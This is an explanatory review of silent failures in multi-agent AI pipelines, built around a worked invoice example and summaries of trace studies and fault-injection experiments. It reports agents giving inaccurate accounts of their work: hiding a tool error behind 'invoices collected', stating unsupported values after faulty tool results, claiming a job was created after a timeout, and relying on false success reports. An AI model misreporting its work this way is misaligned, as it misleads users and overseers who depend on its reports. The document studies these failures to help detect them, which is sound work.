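# Silent errors, unchecked assumptions and unverified completion in multi-agent AI systems

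## How an agent pipeline passes work along

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages or files to complete it. Many such systems are pipelines, in which one agent's output is another's input. For example, one agent gathers data, another analyses it, and a third writes up the result. Each agent depends on work it did not see and receives only a report, often a short one, and any accompanying files. If the first agent leaves an error out of its report, the next agent assumes that a subtask succeeded, or a checking agent applies too narrow a test, the pipeline can run to its end and deliver a wrong answer without any warning.

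### Agents, tools and handoffs

Each agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. A model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are programs it can call to, for example, query a database, search the web or write a file. The software around the model, called the scaffolding or harness, turns the model's text into a tool call, runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Then the cycle repeats. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. If the harness cuts a tool result short, the model has only the shortened version to work with.

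Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which program code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model chooses its next step. A pipeline can contain both. According to the guide, an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as a tool result or the output of a program it has run, to assess its progress. The guide also describes stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations. An agent may therefore stop because it has finished the work or because it has reached a limit, so stopping does not show that the work is complete.

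In a common arrangement, an orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, splits the task into subtasks, assigns them to workers and collects the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a hub with spokes and notes that the workers generally cannot see the full task. A worker told only to add up the invoices in a file cannot know how many invoices the file should contain. Some pipelines also have a verifier, an agent or program that decides whether to accept a result. The verifier can be a few lines of code between two steps, or a second model that evaluates the first one's work and sends it back with comments.

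A handoff is the transfer of a task, a result or evidence from one agent to another. Willison, in *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025), describes a narrower use of the word in OpenAI's software kit for building agents, where a handoff happens when one agent passes the execution itself to another. In the wider sense, a handoff can include very little information. For example, Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, lists the possible states of an agent's task, including completed, failed and input required. It defines "completed" as a task that "has finished successfully". The label doesn't include evidence of success, so the agent has to send that separately, if it sends any.

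Results also spread without a direct message. In *Dittany*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe how each returned result updates a context that the agents share, so later agents may reuse the result in their prompts, tool calls or the final answer. The full record of an execution is its trace, which OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes as a structured record of model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrails (automatic checks). Developers can inspect the whole trace afterwards, but an agent in the middle of the pipeline has only the part that reaches its own context.

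### The invoice example

Suppose a planner, acting as orchestrator, has to report the total value of a company's invoices for one quarter. It has information that the invoicing service holds 300 of them, on three pages of 100, and it instructs a collector to fetch them all. To keep the arithmetic easy, each invoice is for $1,000, but no agent has this figure in advance.

The collector's requests for pages one and three return 100 records each, but its request for page two returns an error message. The collector saves what it has in a file and reports "invoices collected". The planner passes the file to an analyst, which adds up 200 invoices of $1,000 each and gets $200,000. A verifier repeats the addition, gets the same total, and approves it. A writer then puts $200,000 into the final report instead of the correct figure, $300,000.

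The verifier and every worker except the collector followed their instructions, read narrowly, and no agent miscalculated. The analyst correctly summed the file it received, the verifier correctly approved that sum, and the writer copied the number accurately.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems had terms for such a sequence long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave the definitions now in general use, which apply to systems of any size, from a logic gate to a network with human operators. A failure is an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the invoice example, the fault is the failed request for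 page two, the error is a file with 200 records instead of 300, and the failure is the wrong total in the report.

Whether an event is a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When the invoicing service doesn't deliver page two, that is a failure of the service and an external fault for the collector. The collector then delivers an incomplete file, which is its own failure and an external fault for the analyst. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation between components this way, with one component's failure entering the next as a fault. A pipeline of agents is a chain of such steps. Because a fault is whatever somebody has judged to be the cause, people can disagree about it. An engineer who runs the invoicing service would point to the outage, while one who maintains the collector might point to the missing instruction to retry.

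An error does not always cause a failure. If the task had been to find the latest invoice, and that invoice had been on page three, the missing page would have done no harm. Avižienis and colleagues give two general reasons. First, the system may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it before using it. Second, the system may have redundancy, planned or accidental, that keeps the error from causing a failure. They call an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if it is present but undetected. The short file was a latent error from the collector's report to the final total.

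An explicit failure gives a visible signal, such as an error message, a crash or an expired timeout, while a silent failure gives no signal as it occurs, so later steps continue. One incident can contain both. The service failed explicitly, because the collector received an error message. The collector then failed silently, because it sent the planner two reassuring words instead of passing on the error.

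"Silent failure" has several other meanings in the literature, and they pick out different events:

- For Avižienis and colleagues a silent failure is the delivery of no service at all, for example when a component stops sending messages. Their term for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled".
- Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studies failures whose error signal exists somewhere in the system but never reaches a human in a form that he or she can act on. The invoice example qualifies, because of the error message on page two.
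- *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reserves "silent API failure" for a response from a software service that is well formed and consistent with itself, yet wrong, so that no check on the response alone can expose it. The invoice example would qualify only if the service had returned page two as a valid but empty page.
- *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the term to software that passes its unit tests (small automatic tests of individual functions) but violates security requirements.

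A count of silent failures under one of these definitions therefore cannot stand in for a count under another.

### Four accounts of one subtask

Every subtask in a pipeline leaves behind four accounts of what happened: the environment state, what the tool returned, what the worker reported, and what the next agent believes. The environment state is what is actually the case in the files, databases or services that the agents act on. An agent's "belief" here means only what it treats as true when it takes its next step. Wang and colleagues make similar distinctions for other purposes. The places where they say a run can go wrong include the environment, the interface through which an agent acts and observes, the messages between agents, and the agent's own knowledge of the task.

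When the analyst starts work in the invoice example, the four accounts look like this. In the environment, the service holds 300 invoices and the collector's file holds 200. The tool returned two pages and an error message. The collector reported "invoices collected" without giving a number. The analyst treats the file as complete.

Any mismatch between these accounts can occur without the others. A tool result can differ from the environment state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that in web-browsing tests, it is safer to confirm in the underlying system that an order exists than to rely on a confirmation page appearing. An agent's report can also differ from the environment state. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its work with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome that matters is whether the airline database contains a reservation. If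 it doesn't, the message is a false success, a claim of completion that the environment state contradicts.

The gap between a report and the next agent's belief is easier to overlook, because the report may be true. The collector did collect invoices, but its two-word report doesn't say that it collected all of them. The analyst assumes this. The report is accurate as a description of the file, but it is a false success if taken as an answer to the planner's request for 300 invoices. Work continues without any agent establishing which meaning was intended.

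A single agent can lose track of what has happened in its environment in the same way. Wang and colleagues retell a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for Alex to reply, though Alex had never received the question.

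Whether the work is done depends only on the environment state. The other three accounts are evidence of varying quality about that state, and an agent far down the pipeline may have nothing else. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance can be unthinking or even unwilling. On their definition, the less a component does to tolerate another's failures, the more it trusts that component. The analyst that adds up the numbers in whatever file it receives therefore trusts the collector a great deal, whether or not the pipeline's designers intended this.

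### Where the missing page could have come to light

The pipeline offered at least six occasions for noticing that 100 invoices were missing.

| Stage | What was available | Comparison that would have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | An error message in place of page two | Pages received against pages requested |
| Collector's report | A file of 200 records | Records in the file against the 300 in the request |
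| Handoff through the planner | "Invoices collected", with no count | The report against the planner's own instruction |
| Analysis | 200 rows to add up | Rows in the file against the expected number |
| Verification | 200 rows and their sum | The file against the invoicing service, as well as the sum against the file |
| Final report | A total of $200,000 | The number of invoices behind the total against the number in the request |

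The problem is visible without any comparison only at the tool call. After that, an agent needs the number 300 to detect it, and once the collector has reported, only the planner is sure to have that number. The analyst could count its rows and still miss the problem, because 200 is an ordinary number of invoices. Examining the records more closely would not help either, because every one of them is genuine.

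Sun and colleagues describe a travel-planning case with the same structure. The lodging costs $2,880 and the transport $720. Each record is valid by itself, but together they exceed the traveller's $3,000 budget by $600. Finding this error requires checking the combined result against the original request.

The planner can include the missing information in the handoff as a postcondition, a statement about the environment that must be true if an action succeeded. Here, it could be "the file contains 300 different invoices". The analyst and the verifier can then both test this statement without access to the invoicing service. The word "different" matters because a faulty retry that fetched page one a second time would bring the file to 300 rows, and a plain row count would miss the error.

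The verifier in the example correctly checked the sum against the file, but it did not check the file itself. Avižienis and colleagues observe that a detecting mechanism can fail either by raising a false alarm or by giving no signal when something is wrong. The verifier failed in the second way, and its approval gave the writer one more reason to rely on the number.

An error also takes more work to fix the later it is found. The collector can fix it at the tool call by repeating one request. After the final report, somebody has to fetch the page, redo the analysis, verification and writing, and find out who has already acted on the $200,000 figure.

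### When the collector never replies

In a variant of the example, the planner sends the same request and gets no answer. The collector may have crashed before page one or be stuck on page two. It may also have saved all 300 invoices and then lost its connection before reporting back, in which case the environment state is exactly what the planner requested. The planner cannot tell these cases apart because it relies on the worker's report, and none has arrived.

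*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies a distinction between content and timing failures to tool calls, and both versions of the story fit it. A content failure is a result that arrives but is wrong or unusable, and a timing failure is one that arrives too late or never. The paper uses "silent drop" for a timing failure in which the call hangs with no response, which is close to what Avižienis and colleagues mean by silence.

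A timeout can end the planner's wait. It is a limit on waiting time, after which the waiting party stops and treats the operation as failed. The planner then has an explicit signal of failure, though it comes late and doesn't identify the cause. No timeout would have caught the missing $100,000 in the first version of the story, because the collector's message, the analyst's sum, the verifier's approval and the writer's text all arrived promptly.

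## How often multi-agent failures go unnoticed

The invoice example ended either with a wrong total delivered on time or with nothing delivered before a timeout expired. Three groups of researchers have counted failures in large collections of traces, and their counts give some idea of which outcome is more common. All three studied benchmark tasks or example systems, and only one group sorted failures into silent and explicit ones.

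### MAST and how its authors built it

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which later work often starts from, and 1,642 labelled traces from seven open-source frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. Others solve maths problems, repair code or operate everyday apps. Six of the frameworks failed between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, though the tasks differed too much to compare the frameworks fairly.

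Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five of the frameworks. They noted whatever went wrong, without a list of expected failures, and stopped when further reading turned up no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds they had 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

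Their agreement by then was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but it was measured on at most 15 traces, among people who had just settled the definitions together. In a further round on two frameworks and two benchmarks not used to develop the taxonomy, human agreement was 0.79.

A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full collection. It received each trace with the definitions and some labelled examples. On traces that humans had also labelled, its accuracy was 94% and its kappa 0.77. The accuracy figure overstates its performance, because most of the 14 modes are absent from a typical trace and absences are easy to agree on. The model found 77% of the labels that humans had assigned, and 83% of the labels it assigned matched theirs.

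Six of the modes bear directly on errors that pass unnoticed, or on agents that misjudge whether work is finished.

| Failure mode | What it covers | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop, and may carry on needlessly | 12.4% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete data without requesting more | 6.8% |
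| Information withholding | An agent does not share something that could change another agent's decisions | about 0.8% |
| Premature termination | Agents stop before they have exchanged the necessary information or met the objective | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | Agents check a result, but inadequately | 9.1% |

In one trace with the termination problem, an assistant correctly explained that a maths question lacked the information needed to solve it, but its partner kept telling it to continue. In the example of withholding, a supervisor gave an agent an email address as the username for a phone app, although the app's documentation, which the agent had open, specified a phone number. The login failed, and the agent reported only that the credentials were incorrect. In the example of incomplete verification,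 ChatDev's reviewing agents passed a chess program that compiled but had not been tested against the rules of chess.

These six modes make up 43.5% of the labels, but that is not the share of silent failures, because MAST records what went wrong and has no category for whether anyone received a signal. Agents that argue in circles about an unsolvable question are easy to spot, while a mode outside the table, in which an agent's action does not match its own reasoning (13.2%), can easily pass without a warning. The tiny figure for withholding also needs care because, as Cemri and colleagues point out, missing information looks much the same in a trace whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software dropped it from the context.

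### Shares of labels are not shares of runs

Cemri and colleagues' figure of 9.1% for incorrect verification must be a share of labels, not of runs, although they call it prevalence. Their 14 percentages add up to 100, even though a single run can have several labels or none.

An annotator could reasonably give the invoice run four labels: premature termination, because the collector stopped with two of three pages; withholding, because it did not report the error message; failure to ask for clarification, because the planner accepted "invoices collected" without a count; and incomplete verification, for the check of the sum. If this were the only run, each label would make up 25% of the labels but appear in 100% of the runs.

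Real counts in the paper show a similar gap between a failure's share of labels and its share of runs. In 100 runs of ChatDev with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, o1 assigned 293 failure labels. Being unaware of termination conditions accounted for 94 of them, or 32% of the labels, but it appeared in 94% of the runs. With the same model in MetaGPT, this failure appeared in only 3 of 100 runs, so it evidently depends heavily on how a framework organises its agents.

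The mix of models also affects the pooled percentages. CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023 and the weakest in the collection, has a disproportionate influence because its 200 runs have 1,381 labels, almost seven per run. The 200 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder have 506, about two and a half per run.

The paper gives three distributions of failure labels. For all 1,642 traces, system design accounts for 44.2% of the labels, misalignment for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%. For a subset of 210 traces, the first 30 from each framework, the figures are 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. A diagram of the method shows 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%. Later papers do not always quote the same set. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, cites the one with 21.3% for verification.

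All of these figures come from older models, ranging from GPT-4 and CodeLlama, both released in 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to runs with newer models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The problem evidently persists in these models. However, the paper's overall prevalence figures can't show whether it has become more or less common, because they match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal and so can't be an independent measurement.

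Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained a faulty check, which is possible because a bad check does no harm if the work it approves happens to be right. Cemri and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale, with incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. They also report that withholding occurred almost exclusively in failed runs, and conclude that it is especially dangerous. However, the percentages in that comparison are consistent with a sample of 30 runs per framework. If that was the sample size, the finding rests on a single failed run in each of two frameworks.

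MAST is also less suited to pipelines whose agents run separately. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that MAST was derived from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset), which together make up 20.7% of the labels in the full collection, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. The paper adds failures that have no equivalent in MAST, such as not discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

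### MAESTRO: silent failures and timeouts

Of the three studies, only *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for silent failures. It presents a suite of software for running multi-agent systems and recording their behaviour. The researchers assembled 12 example systems, mostly from the official examples of popular frameworks, for tasks such as financial analysis, travel planning and question answering. They ran each system at least 20 times and stopped any run that reached ten minutes. The systems used small, inexpensive models from Google and OpenAI, from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5 mini. Another small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged correctness where a run required it.

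The failures broke down as follows.

| What happened | Share of failures | Apparent grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% | Silent |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | Silent |
| Empty answer | 15.96% | Explicit |
| Exception (a software error) | 6.38% | Explicit |
| Timeout | 1.86% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.54% | Explicit |

Ma and colleagues report that 75.17% of failures were silent semantic failures, meaning those in the content of an answer, and 24.84% were explicit failures. They do not say which rows make up each total, but the top two rows add up to 75.27%, so the grouping in the table is almost certainly the one they used.

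For each timeout, the system delivered about 40 bad answers on time. This is the best available evidence that multi-agent failures do not surface only at timeouts. Some timeouts occurred even though the system had found the correct answer. In one recurring pattern, one agent returned it and another kept rejecting it until time ran out.

The 75% figure comes from a part of the analysis that, according to Ma and colleagues, uses only three of the 12 systems, which they gave the same tasks. The table's title, however, refers to all experiments. The three systems are CRAG, which retrieves documents and answers from them; Plan-and-Execute, which breaks a task into steps and revises its plan as it goes; and LATS, which searches through alternative sequences of steps.

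The share of failures that were silent also depends on which models were tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly failed by giving incomplete answers and GPT-4o-mini tended to fail by giving confident wrong ones, both of which count as silent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite frequently returned nothing, which counts as explicit. More runs of that model would have lowered the silent share, even if the systems were no better at detecting errors. The line between silent and explicit failures is also unclear, because two model judges disagreed about whether a polite refusal was an empty answer or a wrong fact.

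The 75.17% figure is a share of failures, so estimating how often a run fails silently also requires the failure rate. Average accuracy was 70.6% for CRAG and 48.3% for Plan-and-Execute, so they failed in roughly 29% and 52% of cases. Multiplying these rates by 75.17% may not give the right estimate for either system, because the breakdown of failures pools the systems.

### When agents agree on a wrong answer

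*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which several agents work on the same question and try to correct one another. It covered eight datasets, including financial calculations, medical questions, ethical judgements and programming. The agents used open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-OSS-120B. In most non-programming tasks, each agent answered alone in the first round. It then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise its own answer for up to four more rounds. If the group still disagreed after the last round, a moderator chose the answer.

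Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. A language model summarised each debate and assigned labels from a taxonomy that the researchers developed from the same material. To check the taxonomy, the researchers had three annotators per debate describe the errors in 200 failed debates before seeing it. Of the errors the annotators described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

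In 94.9% of the failed debates, the group had a chance to repair an error but didn't, which was labeled a failure of recovery. Failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. A debate can have both labels. When the first majority was wrong, it stayed wrong about two thirds of the time. The agents' confidence rose over the rounds even when their answers were wrong, so it gave no warning of the errors.

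Errors were also common in successful debates. The researchers labelled 500 of these and found at least one error in 91.2%. The main difference was what happened after an error. On the six datasets without programming tasks, an incorrect framing of the question persisted after correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the labelling model was told that the failed debates had failed but was not told the outcome of the successful ones. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences, such as this one.

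The finding relevant to a pipeline is that agreement among agents is weak evidence of a correct result. A collector and an analyst may not fail at these rates, though. Pitre and colleagues note that their debates do not fully represent agents that interact mainly through files, tools or external state, as those in the invoice pipeline do.

### Why the percentages cannot be combined

| Study | What a percentage refers to | Meaning of "silent" |
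|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Labels, of which a run can have several | No such category |
| Ma and colleagues | Failures, each in one category | A plausible-looking but unusable answer, without an explicit system failure |
| Pitre and colleagues | Failed debates, each with any number of labels | No such category |

Applying the MAESTRO definition to the debate study would make nearly every failure silent, because a debate normally ends with an answer whether or not the agents have agreed on one. A figure close to 100% would reflect the rules of the debate more than the behaviour of the agents. Applying the definition to MAST would require rereading the traces, because a label such as "premature termination" fits both a run that crashed and one that delivered half a report.

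The definitions also differ in who must miss the signal. Ma and colleagues take the user's view at the end of a run and call a failure silent if the answer looks plausible and the user can tell it is unusable only by inspecting it. Wu's definition, introduced in the previous section, requires that an error signal existed somewhere and never reached a human in a usable form. The invoice failure counts as silent under both definitions. If a model gives a wrong date from memory, the failure is silent for Ma and colleagues but not for Wu, because no error signal existed. If a collector passes an empty file to an analyst, the error could go unnoticed at the handoff, but MAESTRO would still count the run as an explicit failure if the final answer was also empty.

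### What nobody has measured

No study here gives the rate of silent failure in deployed systems. One obstacle is that commercial agent platforms may not provide full traces. Cemri and colleagues found that one such platform, Manus, solved 60% of their programming tasks, but they left it out of their collection for this reason. They could count its failures but not examine how they happened.

Failures are also hard to notice because companies rarely know the correct result in advance, as researchers do in a benchmark. According to a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, about 75% of teams with agents in production evaluate them without formal benchmarks and rely on comparisons between versions and on feedback from experts and users. User feedback can miss plausible errors, since a user who receives a believable but wrong total of $200,000 has no reason to complain.

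Incident reports have the same weakness. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented failures in production, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. Somebody noticed each of these failures, often because it cost money, so the catalogue could not include a wrong result that everyone accepted. It also lacks a total number of runs, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

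Rates in deployment may be higher or lower than benchmark rates. The same survey found that almost half of the production systems run fewer than five steps before a person evaluates the result, which gives errors fewer steps in which to spread. The trace studies don't report how many errors those people catch, or how often an explicit tool error becomes a silent one as it passes through a pipeline, as the error on page two did.

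An operator could estimate how often failures go unnoticed in its own system by checking a random sample of accepted results against the environment state. For the invoice pipeline, the operator would fetch the invoices again for, say, 100 finished reports. The sample would have to come from reports that nobody had questioned, since any silent failures would still be hidden there.

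## How a tool error disappears before it is reported

The collector in the invoice example left the error on page two out of its report, but it had the error message in its context. Many errors disappear earlier, in the service or in the software between the service and the model, and the model receives what looks like an ordinary result.

### Where software hides the error

Many of the tools that agents use are web services, which agents call through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Each reply has a status code, such as 200 for success, 401 if the caller has not logged in, or 503 if the service is unavailable. However, a service can return 200 with data that doesn't answer the request.

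*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested how often this happens in 15 public research APIs, such as those of literature and gene databases. When asked for more records per page than they allow, 6 of the 14 APIs where this could be tested returned fewer records, with success code 200 and no error. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. If the collector had requested all 300 invoices at once from a service that allowed only 100 per page, it might have received the first 100 with a success code and no error to pass on. The final report would then have said $100,000.

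Commercial services can also fail silently. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a vendor's job search that accepts "part_time" and "fellowship" as job types but returns zero rows and code 200, which means success, for "internship" or "freelance". An agent that relies on this reply would tell a student that there are no internships. The study altered values in requests to five vendors. Where the documentation stated the rule for a value only in prose, 21 of 36 altered requests failed silently, 12 of them at a single vendor. None of the 124 altered requests failed silently where a program could check the rule.

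The software around the model can also remove an error that the service did report, which is called error swallowing. Developers often call a tool through a wrapper, code that handles the tool's errors so that one failed request does not crash the whole run. If the wrapper catches the error on page two and returns an empty list, the collector's code joins lists of 100, 0 and 100 records, and the model receives 200 valid invoices. Wu found a case in software that was supposed to detect failures. A summary function counted checks with the status "fail" but ignored those that had crashed, which had the status "error", so the audit reported that every rule held even though some checks had not worked.

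A retry can also hide an error. If the service keeps track of the caller's position, the failed request for page two may have already moved it forward, and the retry would return page three. The collector would again have 200 invoices, even though the retry appeared to succeed.

Retries are riskier when a tool changes something. If a request times out after the service has carried it out, a retry carries it out again. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, simulated an agent that had to record an invoice and retried failed calls without checking whether they had already taken effect. At the highest fault rate, 76% of its runs produced duplicate effects, yet 96% ended with the invoice recorded. A test that checked only whether the invoice was recorded would have missed most of the duplicates.

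### Loud and quiet faults

A model's response to a failed tool call depends heavily on whether it receives an error message. Several groups have studied this through fault injection, which means introducing a known fault and observing the response.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Each faulted trial contained one fault, which was one of four kinds. Three kinds gave the agent an error message because a call timed out, a tool was missing or a parameter had been renamed. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong result, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list that lacked one item. Another language model, which was not told which trials contained a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

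Agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also flagged one in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so they may have flagged some of the corrupted-value trials even without the corruption. The rates for the three kinds of error message were within one percentage point of one another, which suggests that agents react more to the presence of a message than to what has gone wrong.

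The corrupted values had little effect on the environment's final state. Runs with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, slightly less often than two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). As Kraishan points out, an agent that reads a wrong value may report something false without changing anything. Checking the environment for unwanted changes would not expose such an error, so someone would have to compare the report with the source.

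*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined the answers agents gave after a fault. The test system uses real files, databases and a local web server. It has 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the right answer, and nine kinds of fault. Some faults are temporary, so a retry works half the time, while others persist. Four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

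They gave the correct answer in 45.6% of these runs and reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1%. The remaining 17.3% ended in what the paper calls fabrication, a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact. The fabrication rate ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the smaller Llama model. Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission and 13.2% when it required a login. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", although the correct figure was $48,750.

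"Fabrication" is a strong word for this, because the agent in that run invented nothing and added up its rows correctly. The analyst did the same with its 200 invoices, so its $200,000 is also a fabrication by this definition. The rates also include any wrong answers that an agent would have given without a fault, which probably matters most for the smallest model.

In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues injected a fault at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. Agents rarely questioned faulty data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. The paper concludes that the kind of fault matters more than the model. However, the kind of fault explains only about 6%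 of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so neither helps much in predicting a particular run.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower situation, in which each question required a single value, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply, and the tool never returned a usable one. The main analysis covers 688 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a policy against reading balances. When the tool's reply was marked "error", no response was dishonest under the study's main prompt. When it was marked "ok", the dishonesty rate ranged from 3.5% for a reply cut off before the value to 45.3% for one in which "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

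Cut-off data was the least harmful of these silent faults but the most harmful in the experiments of Kaynar and colleagues, probably because of what was left after the cut. A reply that ends before the account balance leaves no balance to report, whereas half a table still has rows to add up. The missing page of invoices resembles the half table, since the remaining invoices can still be added up.

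*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers replay a fault on their own agent and test a remedy. Mazumder and Lia tried it on five agent configurations with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best configuration, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105 and the worst, with Llama-3.3-70B, passed 77. On average, agents handled timeouts, server errors and refused access well, but passed only about half of the scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Empty results were the hardest, and two agents passed only one of those ten scenarios.

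| Study | Measure | With an error message | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent states a wrong or unsupported value | 6.1–15.3%, by fault | 16.4% (malformed data), 38.3% (partial data) |
| Sethi and colleagues | Agent misstates the value or the reason for refusing | 0.0% | 3.5–45.3%, by fault |
| Mazumder and Lia | Average scenarios passed, out of 10 | 8.6–9.4, by fault | 4.2–5.2, by fault |

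The measures differ too much to average, but their results agree in direction. They also suggest that the collector in the original example was unusual in seeing an error message and not reporting it. More typically, it would have received an empty list from a wrapper.

Still, an agent may give a false report even when it receives an error message. The Llama agent in the *AgentCheck* tests passed only three of ten timeout scenarios. In one failure, the tool for checking a recurring job's schedule timed out, but the agent told the user that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job.

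The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. These results are compatible because the first experiment changed how the same models worked, while the second compared different models. Choosing a reasoning model is therefore not a dependable remedy.

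### When a tool reports a change it did not make

The studies so far mostly concern data that an agent reads, but a success code can be just as misleading after an action. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked changes to airline reservations while the tool still reported success. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on that report, for example by telling the user that it had changed the flight. In 57 of these 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27 it saw the reservation too late, and in 17 it saw it in time but still relied on the report.

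How often agents looked at the reservation again depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false success in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the false success every time. In a separate comparison with four models, when He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back, the number of runs that relied on the false success rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

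### Eight weeks in one production system

Experiments with planted faults cannot show which faults arise in ordinary use. Wu documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its results to one user. In each incident, the system failed for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

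| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus six smaller events | Code that worked on the Linux development machine failed on the Mac that ran the assistant |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program expected a fixed number of lines per item, and the model sometimes left one out |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An alert reached the user without its cause |
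| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Omitted steps and blind spots | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

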